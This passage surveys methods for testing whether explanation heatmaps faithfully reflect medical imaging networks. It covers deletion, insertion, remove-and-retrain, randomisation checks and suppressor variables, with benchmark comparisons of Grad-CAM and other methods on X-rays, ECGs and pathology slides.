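Researchers can compare a heatmap with an outline of the disease, but they have no outline of what the network used. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if researchers knew what was important to a model, they would not need to estimate it. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, by changing the image, the network or the training data and checking whether the outcome fits the explanation.

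### Deletion and insertion

In a deletion test, the researcher removes parts of an image in order of attribution, highest first, rerunning the trained network and plotting its score after each removal. If the attribution is faithful, the score should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better.

Suppose a network gives a chest X-ray a score of 0.90 for pneumothorax, and the researcher cuts the image into quarters. One of the upper quarters contains the trapped air. Method A ranks that quarter first, and method B ranks it third, after the two lower quarters. The researcher removes a quarter by replacing it with the same quarter of an average healthy X-ray.

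| Quarters removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A's order | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Method B's order | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Each removal is a quarter of the way along the horizontal axis, so the areas are:

$$\text{A}=\tfrac14\left(\tfrac{0.90}{2}+0.40+0.25+0.15+\tfrac{0.10}{2}\right)=0.325$$

$$\text{B}=\tfrac14\left(\tfrac{0.90}{2}+0.80+0.55+0.20+\tfrac{0.10}{2}\right)\approx0.513$$

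Method A scores better. An insertion test instead starts from a blank image and adds the highest-scored parts first, so a larger area under the curve is better.

The score can fall because the network has lost its evidence or because the altered picture is unlike anything it saw in training. Hooker and colleagues showed how large the second effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ordinary photographs, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs with the same damage reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was still there, so most of the original drop occurred because the pictures were unfamiliar to the network. *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) limits the problem by removing at most 15% of the pixels.

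### What to put in the gap

The result also depends on what replaces the removed pixels. Suppose the researcher in the example above fills the gaps with black. Trapped air is already nearly black, so method A's first removal barely changes the image. Method B starts with the lower quarters, which contain much of the heart and the diaphragm. A black square there makes the image unlike any real X-ray, and that alone lowers the score.

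| Quarters blacked out | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A's order | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.633 |
| Method B's order | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.445 |

Now B wins, although the network and both explanations are the same as before.

These numbers are invented, but Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of reversal with real ones in *Back to the Baseline*. They ran deletion tests on more than 15 attribution methods, using over 2,000 photographs and many fills, including single colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the fill.

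How a faithfulness test alters pixels partly determines which explanation method scores best, even for a linear model. If pixel $i$ has weight $w_i$ and value $x_i$, replacing it with a fill value $c$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i-c)$. With a black fill, $c=0$ and the drop is $w_ix_i$, which is exactly the score that gradient × input gives the pixel, so that method gets the best possible result. If the researcher adds random noise to the pixel instead, the change depends only on $w_i$ and the noise, and Picard and colleagues find that the plain gradient scores best.

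Insertion rankings were much steadier, but Picard and colleagues don't think this makes insertion more reliable. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of fill, and methods accumulate 80% of their score while the image is still far from natural. The steady rankings may only reflect which methods get the network out of that state fastest. Among the fills they tested, those that removed more information also produced stranger images.

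Gevaert and colleagues seem to contradict this. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, deletion scores computed with constant, blurred and random fills correlated at 0.75 to 0.87, and they conclude that one fill is usually enough. But they calculated these correlations across images, for one explanation method at a time. An image with a high initial score tends to have a large area under the deletion curve whichever fill is used, so the correlations can be high even if the ranking of the methods changes with the fill.

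Choosing a fill is harder for medical images, because a value meant to represent missing information can look like a symptom. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, studied chest X-rays, brain MRI and oesophageal manometry, which records pressure in the gullet during swallowing. In manometry, low values can mean that the muscle has failed to contract, so a fill of zeros can resemble disease. The team ran deletion tests with three fills: the average of the image, the midpoint between its lowest and highest values, and the pixel-by-pixel average of healthy cases. The results varied with the fill, and the team found no clear criterion for choosing one. The average of healthy cases is an imperfect fill even though it represents healthy tissue, because it doesn't line up with any particular patient's ribs.

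They also built a reference map by taking an integrated gradients map and erasing everything outside the region that experts had marked as diseased. They expected this map to score well if deletion measured medically meaningful faithfulness. It didn't consistently score well, so they stopped treating deletion as such a measure. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it doesn't show that deletion failed to measure faithfulness to the network. As they acknowledge, the network may have used information outside the marked region, in which case a poor score for the reference map would be correct.

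Integrated gradients compares the image with a baseline, which researchers must similarly choose before any test begins. Geiger and colleagues did compare black, blurred and healthy-tissue baselines. For the healthy baseline, they used a generative model to produce a disease-free version of each patient's image. The table gives the share of the attribution that fell outside the expert's region, so lower is better.

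| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (zeros) | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| Blurred copy | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Random noise | 92% | 94% | 82% |
| Generated healthy version | 75% | 85% | 60% |

Blur performs better than black on chest X-rays but worse on the other two. The healthy version performs best on all three, but these results measure localisation rather than faithfulness, and a generated image can introduce other differences.

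With a vision transformer, a researcher can avoid the fill problem by blocking the network's attention to a patch instead of painting over it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* recommends this method and notes that it is not yet common in medical imaging.

Some researchers already discount deletion results on medical images. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) introduces a heatmap method whose finely detailed version scored worse than most rivals on deletion for medical images but not for ordinary photographs. The paper attributes this to the metric, because replacing tissue produces very unnatural inputs. That may be right, but the explanation also favors the paper's own method, and repeating the test with a different fill for the deleted regions would have been a good check.

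### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of giving a network unfamiliar images. The researcher uses an explanation method to score every pixel in every training and test image, replaces a fixed share of the highest-scored pixels with an average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images. Because this network was trained on altered images, a fall in its accuracy on the altered test images should reflect lost information. The explanation method scores better when accuracy falls further.

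Retraining the model after deleting features was tested on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. Without retraining, accuracy fell early even under the worst possible ranking of features, which made that ranking look quite good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until the 12 uninformative features had been removed, which correctly showed that the ranking was poor.

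On three collections of photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (which discards negative gradients in the backward pass) all did worse than a random ranking of the pixels. Two methods that combine squared or varying gradients from noisy copies of the image did far better than random. Hooker and colleagues didn't include Grad-CAM, LIME or SHAP. The experiment required training five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, which is far more computation than most clinical teams could justify for one figure.

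Besides requiring a lot of computation, ROAR evaluates an explanation of one network by training another. Suppose the original network diagnoses pneumonia from a scanner's marker, and a faithful heatmap highlights the marker. When the researcher removes the marker and trains a new network, that network may learn to use the lungs and do just as well, so the faithful heatmap gets a poor score. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison, arguing that it measures which features are informative in the data rather than which ones a particular model uses. They add that the position or shape of the removed regions may reveal the label.

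Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring a finished heatmap improved its score in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later variant designed to fix some of ROAR's faults. The blur can't add information about the network, because it has no access to the network.

The likely cause is that a solid block of missing pixels removes more information than the same number of scattered ones, since the neighbours of a single missing pixel largely reveal what was there. Song and colleagues removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs, using random patterns that contained no information about a network. The retrained network was right 71% of the time when the missing pixels were scattered, but only 28% of the time when they formed one rectangle.

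Grad-CAM produces smooth blobs, so it probably starts with an advantage over methods that score single pixels. The two successful methods in Hooker and colleagues' study also tended to remove whole objects, which may explain part of their success. The failure of the other three is harder to attribute to scattered pixels, because the random pixels that outperformed them were scattered too.

### Randomising the network

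Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and made a new heatmap of the same image at each stage. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so if the heatmap still looks like the original, it can't have depended much on that learning.

In a second version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its heatmaps with those of a normally trained network. In their medical example, if an explanation stays the same after someone randomly reassigns the diagnoses in a set of CT scans, it didn't explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

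Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, as did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Randomizing the weights hardly changed their maps, which resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no training.

The result for integrated gradients was less clear. The outline of a bird remained visible after the team had randomised several blocks of layers, because the method multiplies gradients by the difference between the image and its baseline. But the signs of the scores had changed so much that their rank correlation with the original map was close to zero. Someone checking by eye could easily have concluded that the map had barely changed.

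The test is easy to pass. A map of random static would pass because it would change every time, and Gevaert and colleagues cite work showing that noisy methods may benefit from this. When Grad-CAM passes, it shows that its maps depend on the weights, which is necessary for faithfulness but far from sufficient.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that failing a sanity check can also mislead, because the result depends on the data. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, trained and untrained networks may both produce a map of that object because there is nothing else to highlight. The study therefore trained networks on images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the check by highlighting that object.

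Gevaert and colleagues found more evidence of this when they ran the weight test on eight datasets. XRAI, a method that scores regions using integrated gradients, passed on handwritten digits, the only data its inventors had used for the test, but failed on other datasets. Guided backpropagation failed on all eight. They recommend running the test on one's own data and measuring numerically how much the maps change. The test is especially useful for less familiar relatives of Grad-CAM. *SVD-Fusion CAM* reports that maps from one of them, Eigen-CAM, had a correlation of 1.000 with the originals after the network had lost its ability to classify.

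### Data with a known answer

Researchers can also create data in which they know what the network has to use. Geiger and colleagues took brain scans of healthy people, added a tumour-shaped object to a random half of them, and trained a network to tell the two groups apart. Since the object is the only systematic difference, a faithful map should highlight it, and the untouched scan shows the same image without it. Integrated gradients maps matched the object best when the baseline was the untouched scan, and got steadily worse as the baseline moved towards black.

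This avoids the fill problem because the researcher has a real "before" image. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues for such data in general because, without true attributions, most metrics give only a rough idea of how methods compare.

However, the researcher knows how the images differ, but not necessarily which differences the network used. The network might detect only the object's rim, or a faint seam where it meets the surrounding tissue. A faithful map would then leave out most of the object and get a mediocre overlap score. Artificial tumours may also be much easier to find than real disease, so a method that works on them could still fail on a faint shadow in a lung.

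### When a faithful explanation credits an irrelevant feature

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* that a good model may need a feature that has no association with the disease, known in statistics as a suppressor variable. This would remain a problem even if researchers could measure faithfulness perfectly.

One of their examples concerns a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure also rises with age, so the model has to correct for it. In a simplified version, let $y$ be 1 for patients with the disease and 0 for the others, and let $d$ be the effect of age, which is independent of $y$. The model sees two features:

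$$x_1=y+d\ \ \text{(blood pressure)},\qquad x_2=d\ \ \text{(age)}$$

The best model is $f=x_1-x_2$, which always predicts $y$ correctly. In this example, two patients have the same blood pressure. The SHAP values are calculated assuming that the average blood pressure is 2.5, the average age effect is 2, and the features are independent.

| Patient | Disease | Blood pressure | Age | Output | SHAP, blood pressure | SHAP, age |
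|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Yes | 4 | 3 | 1 | +1.5 | −1 |
| Q | No | 4 | 4 | 0 | +1.5 | −2 |

A clinician who looks at patient Q will probably conclude, wrongly, from the −2 that old age counts against the disease. Age is unrelated to who has the disease and only indicates how much of the blood pressure reading to ignore. The explanation would do harm if it led the clinician to suspect the disease less in older patients generally.

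For someone debugging the model, the same age score of −2 is correct and useful. If a hospital's records leave out the patient's age and the software fills in the average, the output for patient Q rises from 0 to 2, and a healthy person gets a positive result. An explanation that gave age a score of zero would hide this weakness.

Haufe and colleagues go further and question whether it makes sense to say that such a model "uses" age at all. As a patient gets older, $x_1$ and $x_2$ rise together and the output stays the same. Deletion changes age but not blood pressure, which creates a combination that could not arise that way in a real patient. Accuracy then falls, so methods that assign importance to age look faithful. Gradients, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, LIME and SHAP all assign importance to suppressors. So do the weights of a simple linear model, so choosing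 a model that is interpretable by design doesn't avoid the problem.

This objection seems stronger against what people conclude from explanations than against faithfulness itself. The formula $x_1-x_2$ depends on $x_2$, so an account of the model that left it out would be inaccurate. The clinician also needs to know that age and the disease are uncorrelated. When the inputs are a table of features, a researcher can report each feature's correlation with the disease next to its score.

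Images are more difficult. A network might use an empty corner of an X-ray to estimate the exposure and correct for it. A faithful map would highlight the corner, and a radiologist might reject a sound model because it seemed to be taking a shortcut. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) proposes a method that reduces the importance assigned to suppressors, such as this corner, while still explaining the model's own outputs, but it needs the training data and enough cases similar to the one being explained.

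### When the measures disagree

The tests often disagree, as their different weaknesses would suggest. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), summarising earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues, reports that several popular faithfulness metrics correlate only weakly and that one metric's highest-ranked method is often another's lowest. Gevaert and colleagues extended that work to more metrics and datasets and also found mostly low correlations. A review, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), found that ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion ranked methods differently. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd map that can outscore leading methods on existing metrics.

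Results don't transfer well between datasets either. Gevaert and colleagues compared DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, with DeepLift, the method it builds on, which needs less computation. On most metrics, DeepSHAP did better on 60–80% of the ImageNet photographs, but on almost all metrics, DeepLift did better on a majority of the handwritten digit images.

Faithfulness metrics can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. Suppose a patient has pneumonia in both lungs, and the network gives a score of 0.90 whether it sees one lung or both. An explanation marks only the left lung. A test called sufficiency keeps the marked part and hides the rest. The score stays at 0.90 because the left lung is enough for the diagnosis, so the explanation does perfectly. Another test, comprehensiveness, hides the marked part instead. The score again stays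 at 0.90, this time because the network can still see the disease in the right lung, and the explanation fails completely.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Each can also conflict with infidelity, which checks whether the attribution scores predict how the output changes when the input does. The paper argues that "accurately reflects the model's behaviour" is an incomplete definition of faithfulness, which researchers must complete according to how the explanation will be used. A team that suspects its network depends on a scanner's marker should hide the marker and see whether the score falls. To learn whether a nodule is enough for a positive result, it should keep the nodule and hide everything else. Choosing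 the test before seeing the results also makes it harder to pick whichever metric favours the team's preferred method.

So many metrics are available that a researcher who tries enough of them will probably find one that gives Grad-CAM a favorable score. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) identified 362 publications on evaluating explanations without human participants, sorted their metrics into 41 groups, and found no consensus on which to use. That number somewhat overstates the disagreement about faithfulness, because the groups also cover other qualities, such as simplicity, stability and computing time.

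### Whether this excuses choosing by popularity

The disagreement weakens the criticism that clinical researchers ignore an agreed ranking of methods by faithfulness, because no such ranking exists. A team that used Grad-CAM could truthfully say that it didn't know which method was the most faithful.

Testing can still be useful. Picking the best of several reasonable methods requires an accurate measure, but a cruder one may be enough to expose a method that does no better than chance. Gevaert and colleagues checked for this by comparing each method with a map of random scores. On handwritten digits, most methods beat the random map on nearly every metric. On small pictures of clothing, the Grad-CAM family and several gradient methods did significantly worse than the rest. A researcher could find a problem like this without settling which metric is best.

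Song and colleagues' rectangles show that a blob can score higher than scattered pixels without containing any information, so a fair comparison with chance should test Grad-CAM against random blobs of a similar size. For chest X-rays, a heatmap from a different patient would be an even stricter control. It has the right texture and usually covers the right part of the body, so scoring higher than it would show that the map contains information specific to the patient.

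Deletion and weight randomisation require no training and little computing time. For a network that takes 10 milliseconds per image, a deletion test with 20 steps on 200 images takes about 40 seconds, and running it with three fills takes about two minutes. If Grad-CAM can't beat the random blobs under any of the fills, printing its heatmaps as explanations is hard to justify. If it beats them with one fill but not with another, the team can report both results and leave the question open.

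The dental and bone reviews found no sign that clinical teams had tried the metrics and got conflicting answers, so the metrics' unreliability is also a weaker excuse for not using them.

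## How the popular methods score on medical data

Few clinical teams test the heatmaps they publish, but several research groups have compared explanation methods on X-rays, ECGs and other medical data. A clinical team could use these comparisons to choose a method without running its own tests. However, only some of the groups measured faithfulness, while others measured localisation or robustness.

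### Overlap with the regions experts mark

A comparison from 2022 partly supports the most popular method. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) describes it as the first human benchmark for chest X-ray heatmaps. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection. Three others outlined the same findings separately, to give a human score for comparison with the heatmaps. The researchers then applied seven explanation methods to a DenseNet-121: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, integrated gradients, DeepLift, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion.

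Grad-CAM generally localised best, but its overlap with the outlines (mean intersection over union) was on average 24% lower than the second group of radiologists achieved, and its hit rate was 29% lower. For lung lesions, its overlap was 76% lower. It performed worst on small and irregularly shaped findings, as expected given its coarse grid. Its overlap was higher than the radiologists' for two findings, atelectasis and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material).

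This is a reasonable argument for using Grad-CAM to show readers where disease is, but it is weaker evidence of faithfulness. The network detected support devices such as tubes and pacemakers with an AUC of 0.969, yet Grad-CAM's highest-scored pixel fell on the device only 36% of the time. The researchers acknowledged that it is hard to tell whether the model or the explanation method causes poor localisation.

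In *Comparative evaluation of explainable vision models for bone tumour detection on radiographs*, Jones Ortega, Memon and colleagues (2026) compared Grad-CAM with two of its variants, Grad-CAM++ and Layer-CAM. They trained three convolutional networks and used 384 X-rays on which experts had outlined a tumour. For the overlap score, they compared the outline with the heatmap's highest-scoring 15% of pixels. They also counted how often the heatmap reached at least half its maximum anywhere in the tumour. The ranges in the table cover the three methods.

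| Network | Accuracy | Mean overlap | Tumour highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Large | 83.3% | 0.091–0.095 | 78–87% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 83.3% | 0.089–0.092 | 79–81% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 87.7% | 0.064–0.071 | 23–24% |

Changing the network made much more difference than changing the method. Grad-CAM had the highest overlap on two networks and the lowest on the third, always by less than 0.01.

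The overlap scores are very low, partly because of how the team calculated them. In 262 of the 384 X-rays, the tumour covered about 2% of the image or less. A highlighted region covering 15% of the image would score at most about 0.14 on a tumour that small, even if it contained the entire tumour. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing the methods than for judging how well any of them found the tumours.

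ConvNeXt-Tiny was the most accurate network, but its heatmaps rarely highlighted the tumour. The network may use the surrounding bone, or all three methods may be poorly suited to its final layer. Jones Ortega and colleagues say their measurements concern location, not faithfulness, so the results can't show which is the case.

### Regions the model needs

Overlap is better evidence of faithfulness if researchers first check that the model depends on the marked region. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, did this for six models that take an image and a question and answer in words. They asked each model whether a chest X-ray showed a particular finding. They kept a case only if it met three conditions:

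- The model answered correctly.
- It changed its answer when an image editor removed the finding from the expert's box.
- It kept its answer when the editor altered the rest of the image.

This left 3,940 cases across the six models. For one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, only 2.3% of the questions passed when it answered directly. It got the others wrong or answered them correctly without clearly depending on the marked region. So for most questions, overlap with the expert's box would have been a poor measure of what this model used.

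The team tested 11 existing methods. The table shows the overlap for five of them, as a percentage, when the models answered directly.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 |

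Grad-CAM came third on the first dataset and fourth on the other two. Gradient-weighted attention scored highest among the existing methods on ImaGenome and PadChest-GR because its boxes contained at least 99.9% of the marked region on average. The boxes probably covered most of the X-ray, which works fairly well when the marked regions are large, but not on VinDr-CXR, where occlusion was clearly ahead.

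The ranking also depends on the cut-off researchers choose when they turn a heatmap into a box, because they ignore every pixel that scores below it. With one fixed cut-off, occlusion beat integrated gradients by 20.4 to 13.2, averaged over all the data. When Xiong and colleagues tuned the cut-off for each method and model, integrated gradients came out slightly ahead, by 26.4 to 25.8.

Xiong and colleagues also introduced their own method, MedFocus, which had the best overlap on all three datasets. It hides one anatomical region at a time and reports the one whose removal most reduces the probability of the model's answer. MedFocus scored 54.3 on ImaGenome, but it may have an advantage there because it takes its list of regions from that dataset. On VinDr-CXR, it beat occlusion by only about one percentage point.

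Even this design can't fully measure faithfulness, because the model may have needed only part of what was in the box.

### Faithfulness on ECGs

In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) tested faithfulness more directly, using 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients in Utrecht. They reduced each ten-second recording to a median beat, a single representative heartbeat with less noise. They then trained ten convolutional networks for each of nine diagnostic classes, using different random starting weights. Mean AUC was above 0.95 for every class. They applied 12 explanation methods to the networks, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and three versions of SHAP.

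Their main faithfulness test was a version of the deletion test, so a lower final AUC is better. They replaced the highest-scored data points with values interpolated from neighbouring points, plus some random noise, 1% at a time until they had altered 30% of the input.

| Method used to choose the points | AUC after altering 30% |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | About 0.50 |
| DeepLiftSHAP, gradient × input, plain gradients | About 0.65 |
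| Most other methods | About 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.92 |

The networks ended up doing no better than guessing when SmoothGrad selected the points, but they still worked well when Grad-CAM selected them. Grad-CAM, the most popular method for medical images, was therefore the worst of the 12 at finding the points these networks relied on.

The design of the networks probably explains this. They halve the time resolution every two layers, so the final layer keeps little detail about when something happened in the heartbeat. They also combine eight leads, which record the heart from different angles, in the first layer. A Grad-CAM map from a later layer can't separate the leads, so it gives all eight the same score at each moment. Arends and colleagues cite earlier work by Goettling and colleagues in which methods of this type often did poorly on ECGs.

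The test may exaggerate some of the differences. Picard and colleagues found that adding noise to pixels favours plain gradients, and SmoothGrad is an average of gradients. But this bias probably doesn't explain Grad-CAM's result, since methods that aren't based on gradients alone, such as DeepLiftSHAP, also did far better. The 12 methods also didn't include a random ranking, so it is unclear how far altering 30% of the points at random would lower the AUC.

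SmoothGrad did worse on another test, in which the team randomised the weights of a network for atrial fibrillation. Its maps kept some correlation with the originals, as did those from plain gradients and guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM's correlation fell to nearly zero, as it should. The two tests therefore rank SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM in opposite orders, though the randomisation result is weaker evidence because it comes from a single network.

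Comparing the ten networks for each diagnosis also shows how much a heatmap can depend on one training run. SmoothGrad maps from different networks had an average correlation of 0.82. Agreement between networks varied most for Grad-CAM, with a standard deviation of 0.39. Two networks can reach the same diagnosis in different ways, so some variation may faithfully reflect those differences. Still, retraining the same network might give a researcher quite a different Grad-CAM map.

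The results for SHAP differed by version. DeepLiftSHAP was among the four best methods in the main test, while GradientSHAP and Shapley sampling were not. GradientSHAP's maps were almost identical to those from integrated gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input, with a correlation of 0.96. DeepLiftSHAP agreed much less with closely related methods, with correlations as low as 0.34.

Popular methods can still identify the features an ECG network relies on better than chance. *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* applied Grad-CAM and integrated gradients to an arrhythmia model and compared the explanations with random scores. Removing the 20% of features that scored highest reduced the model's confidence by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% for random scores. The comparison doesn't show which of the two methods was better.

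### Faithfulness on medical images

Grad-CAM has done better in some image tests. In the breast MRI study, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, it had the best overall deletion result among methods that explain a chosen class. Gradient attention rollout did better when the researchers counted only the highest-scored regions, and the ranking depended on how they removed image patches. The two methods had similar scores overall, even though their maps looked different on scans without a lesion.

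A newer version of Grad-CAM isn't necessarily more faithful. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, the original Grad-CAM beat Grad-CAM++ on both deletion and insertion, on 180 medical images and on 180 ordinary photographs. The paper was promoting a different method, so there was no obvious reason to favour either version. Clinical teams that switch to Grad-CAM++ because it sounds like an improvement may get less faithful explanations.

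*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, which Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues presented at a 2026 workshop on explainable computer vision, examined whether the best method changes with the network. The study compared 11 methods on three networks: the convolutional ResNet-50, the transformer ViT-Base, and CLIP, whose image model learned by matching pictures with captions. The data were ordinary photographs and ten medical datasets from MedMNIST, a public collection of small images that includes CT, retinal scans, skin photographs and breast ultrasound.

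The study ranked the methods on six metrics and averaged the ranks. Insertion, deletion and infidelity measured faithfulness, and sensitivity measured robustness. The study describes the other two as localisation metrics, but neither uses expert outlines. Both start from a blurred image, restore the highest-scored regions and check whether the network's prediction recovers, which makes them closer to an insertion test.

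| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 1st | 11th | 7th |
| Grad-CAM | 4th | 1st | 2nd |
| Occlusion | 3rd | 5th | 1st |

These overall ranks suggest that a method that is good for one network can be bad for another. The pattern is plausible, but the exact ranks are unreliable. They go up to 12th, although there were only 11 methods. The summary also doesn't match the detailed results in the supplement. For Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 and ordinary photographs, the average rank is 2.67 in the summary and 4.50 in the supplement.

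Averaging the supplement's ResNet-50 ranks over the ten medical datasets gives a different order. Plain gradients come first with an average rank of 5.4, and Grad-CAM comes last with 6.8. Grad-CAM even ranks below a version of integrated gradients that follows random paths, which Kowsar and colleagues included as a lower bound. But the first and last methods are only 1.4 places apart, so a few different datasets or metrics could easily change the order.

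The two supposed localisation metrics make the averages even less informative. Their values are identical throughout the ResNet-50 results, so the same measurement counts twice. Nearly every method also scores about 0.5 on both metrics for several medical datasets. For two of the datasets, the network put effectively every image in the same class, and Kowsar and colleagues note that these metrics fail in such cases.

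On 156 breast ultrasound images, with ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had by far the best deletion score (0.41, against 0.72 for the next best method) and by far the worst insertion score (0.47, against 0.77 for the next worst). Grad-CAM would have looked like the most faithful of the 11 methods to a researcher who measured faithfulness only by deletion, and the least faithful to one who used only insertion.

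Its good result on ViT-Base is somewhat better supported. In the supplement, it tied for first place on ordinary photographs, and it also did well on a transformer in the breast MRI study. But it was not the best method for the vision-language models that Xiong and colleagues tested, which also contain transformers.

### Robustness to noise and retraining

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues tested whether explanations remain stable when an image changes slightly. They used skin photographs, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays from MedMNIST, with four convolutional networks and four transformers. Eight of the ten explanation methods were for the convolutional networks.

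They altered the images by reducing the contrast, compressing the files as JPEGs or adding speckle noise. They also designed an attack that changes each pixel by less than 1% of the brightness range to distort the explanation without changing the diagnosis. The table shows how closely the explanation maps for the altered images matched the original maps for ResNet-50 on skin images. A score of 1 means the maps were identical after light smoothing.

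| Change to the image | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower contrast | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| JPEG compression | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Speckle noise | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Deliberate attack | Not in the top four | 0.62 | 0.78 |

Grad-CAM++ resisted ordinary noise best, and SmoothGrad resisted the attack best. But when Repetto and colleagues compared the maps pixel by pixel instead, SmoothGrad often did best under ordinary noise too. On transformers, they tested two less common methods, AttnLRP and LibraGrad, and the best method again depended on the type of noise and the metric.

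SmoothGrad's scores hardly changed from one kind of noise to another. This may be because the method adds its own random noise, so two runs on the same unaltered image would also differ. If so, the scores underestimate how well it withstands changes to the image. Running it twice on the same unaltered image would show how much of the variation comes from the method.

The contrast result is the easiest to interpret because the network's accuracy on skin images stayed at about 0.90. Accuracy fell to 0.77 with JPEG compression and 0.73 with speckle noise, so some predictions must have changed, and a faithful explanation may have to change with them.

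Elangovan and Ting studied another kind of stability, whether a heatmap stays the same as training continues. They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, including pneumonia, tuberculosis and COVID-19. They made heatmaps at two stages of training, using 2,430 X-rays that all three networks classified correctly both times, and measured how much the earlier and later maps overlapped.

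| Network | Layer-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looks the most stable with Layer-CAM, and DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that researchers shouldn't call a model's explanations stable without naming the method, which seems right. But stability isn't necessarily good here, because the team retrained previously fixed layers between the two stages, and the networks may have started to use different evidence.

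They also write that Grad-CAM dominates medical imaging because of historical convention, not because anyone has validated how well it suits particular networks. That fits the lack of testing in the clinical reviews. However, they didn't test the original Grad-CAM or investigate how researchers choose a method.

### Attention heatmaps in pathology

Attention heatmaps for pathology slides have a more basic problem. In a simple version of the usual model, the score for a slide is

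$$\sum_k a_k s_k$$

where $a_k$ is the attention weight of tile $k$ and $s_k$ is the score that the final layer would give the tile by itself. A heatmap of the attention weights shows only $a_k$. Suppose one tile has a weight of 0.6 and a score of 0.5, so it adds 0.3 to the total. Another has a weight of only 0.1 but a score of 8, so it adds 0.8. The heatmap would highlight the first tile although the second contributed more.

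Real slide models are often more complex, but the concern still applies. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) notes that tiles with low attention can contribute substantially to the prediction. *SCALE* (2026) adds that attention maps mainly show where the evidence is concentrated, not which tissue features the model responded to. If those features are spread over the whole slide, knowing where they are may explain very little.

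The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends using attention maps for a quick look, then confirming the results with higher-resolution methods or expert annotations. Expert annotations would check only localisation. For Grad-CAM, the review warns that combining tiles can weaken or distort the gradients, and recommends sanity checks and insertion and deletion tests.

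*Dual-stream attention-guided learning for weakly supervised whole slide image classification* (2025) ran deletion and insertion tests on only ten tissue patches. The tests compared slide models, all explained with Grad-CAM, so a pathologist can't use the results to choose between Grad-CAM and an attention map.

Deletion tests should be easier to run on many slide models than on X-ray networks, because these models accept any number of tiles and a researcher can leave out the highest-scored ones without filling the gap. Such tests would be a practical way to compare attention with other methods on the same slides.

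### A meta-analysis with conflicting numbers

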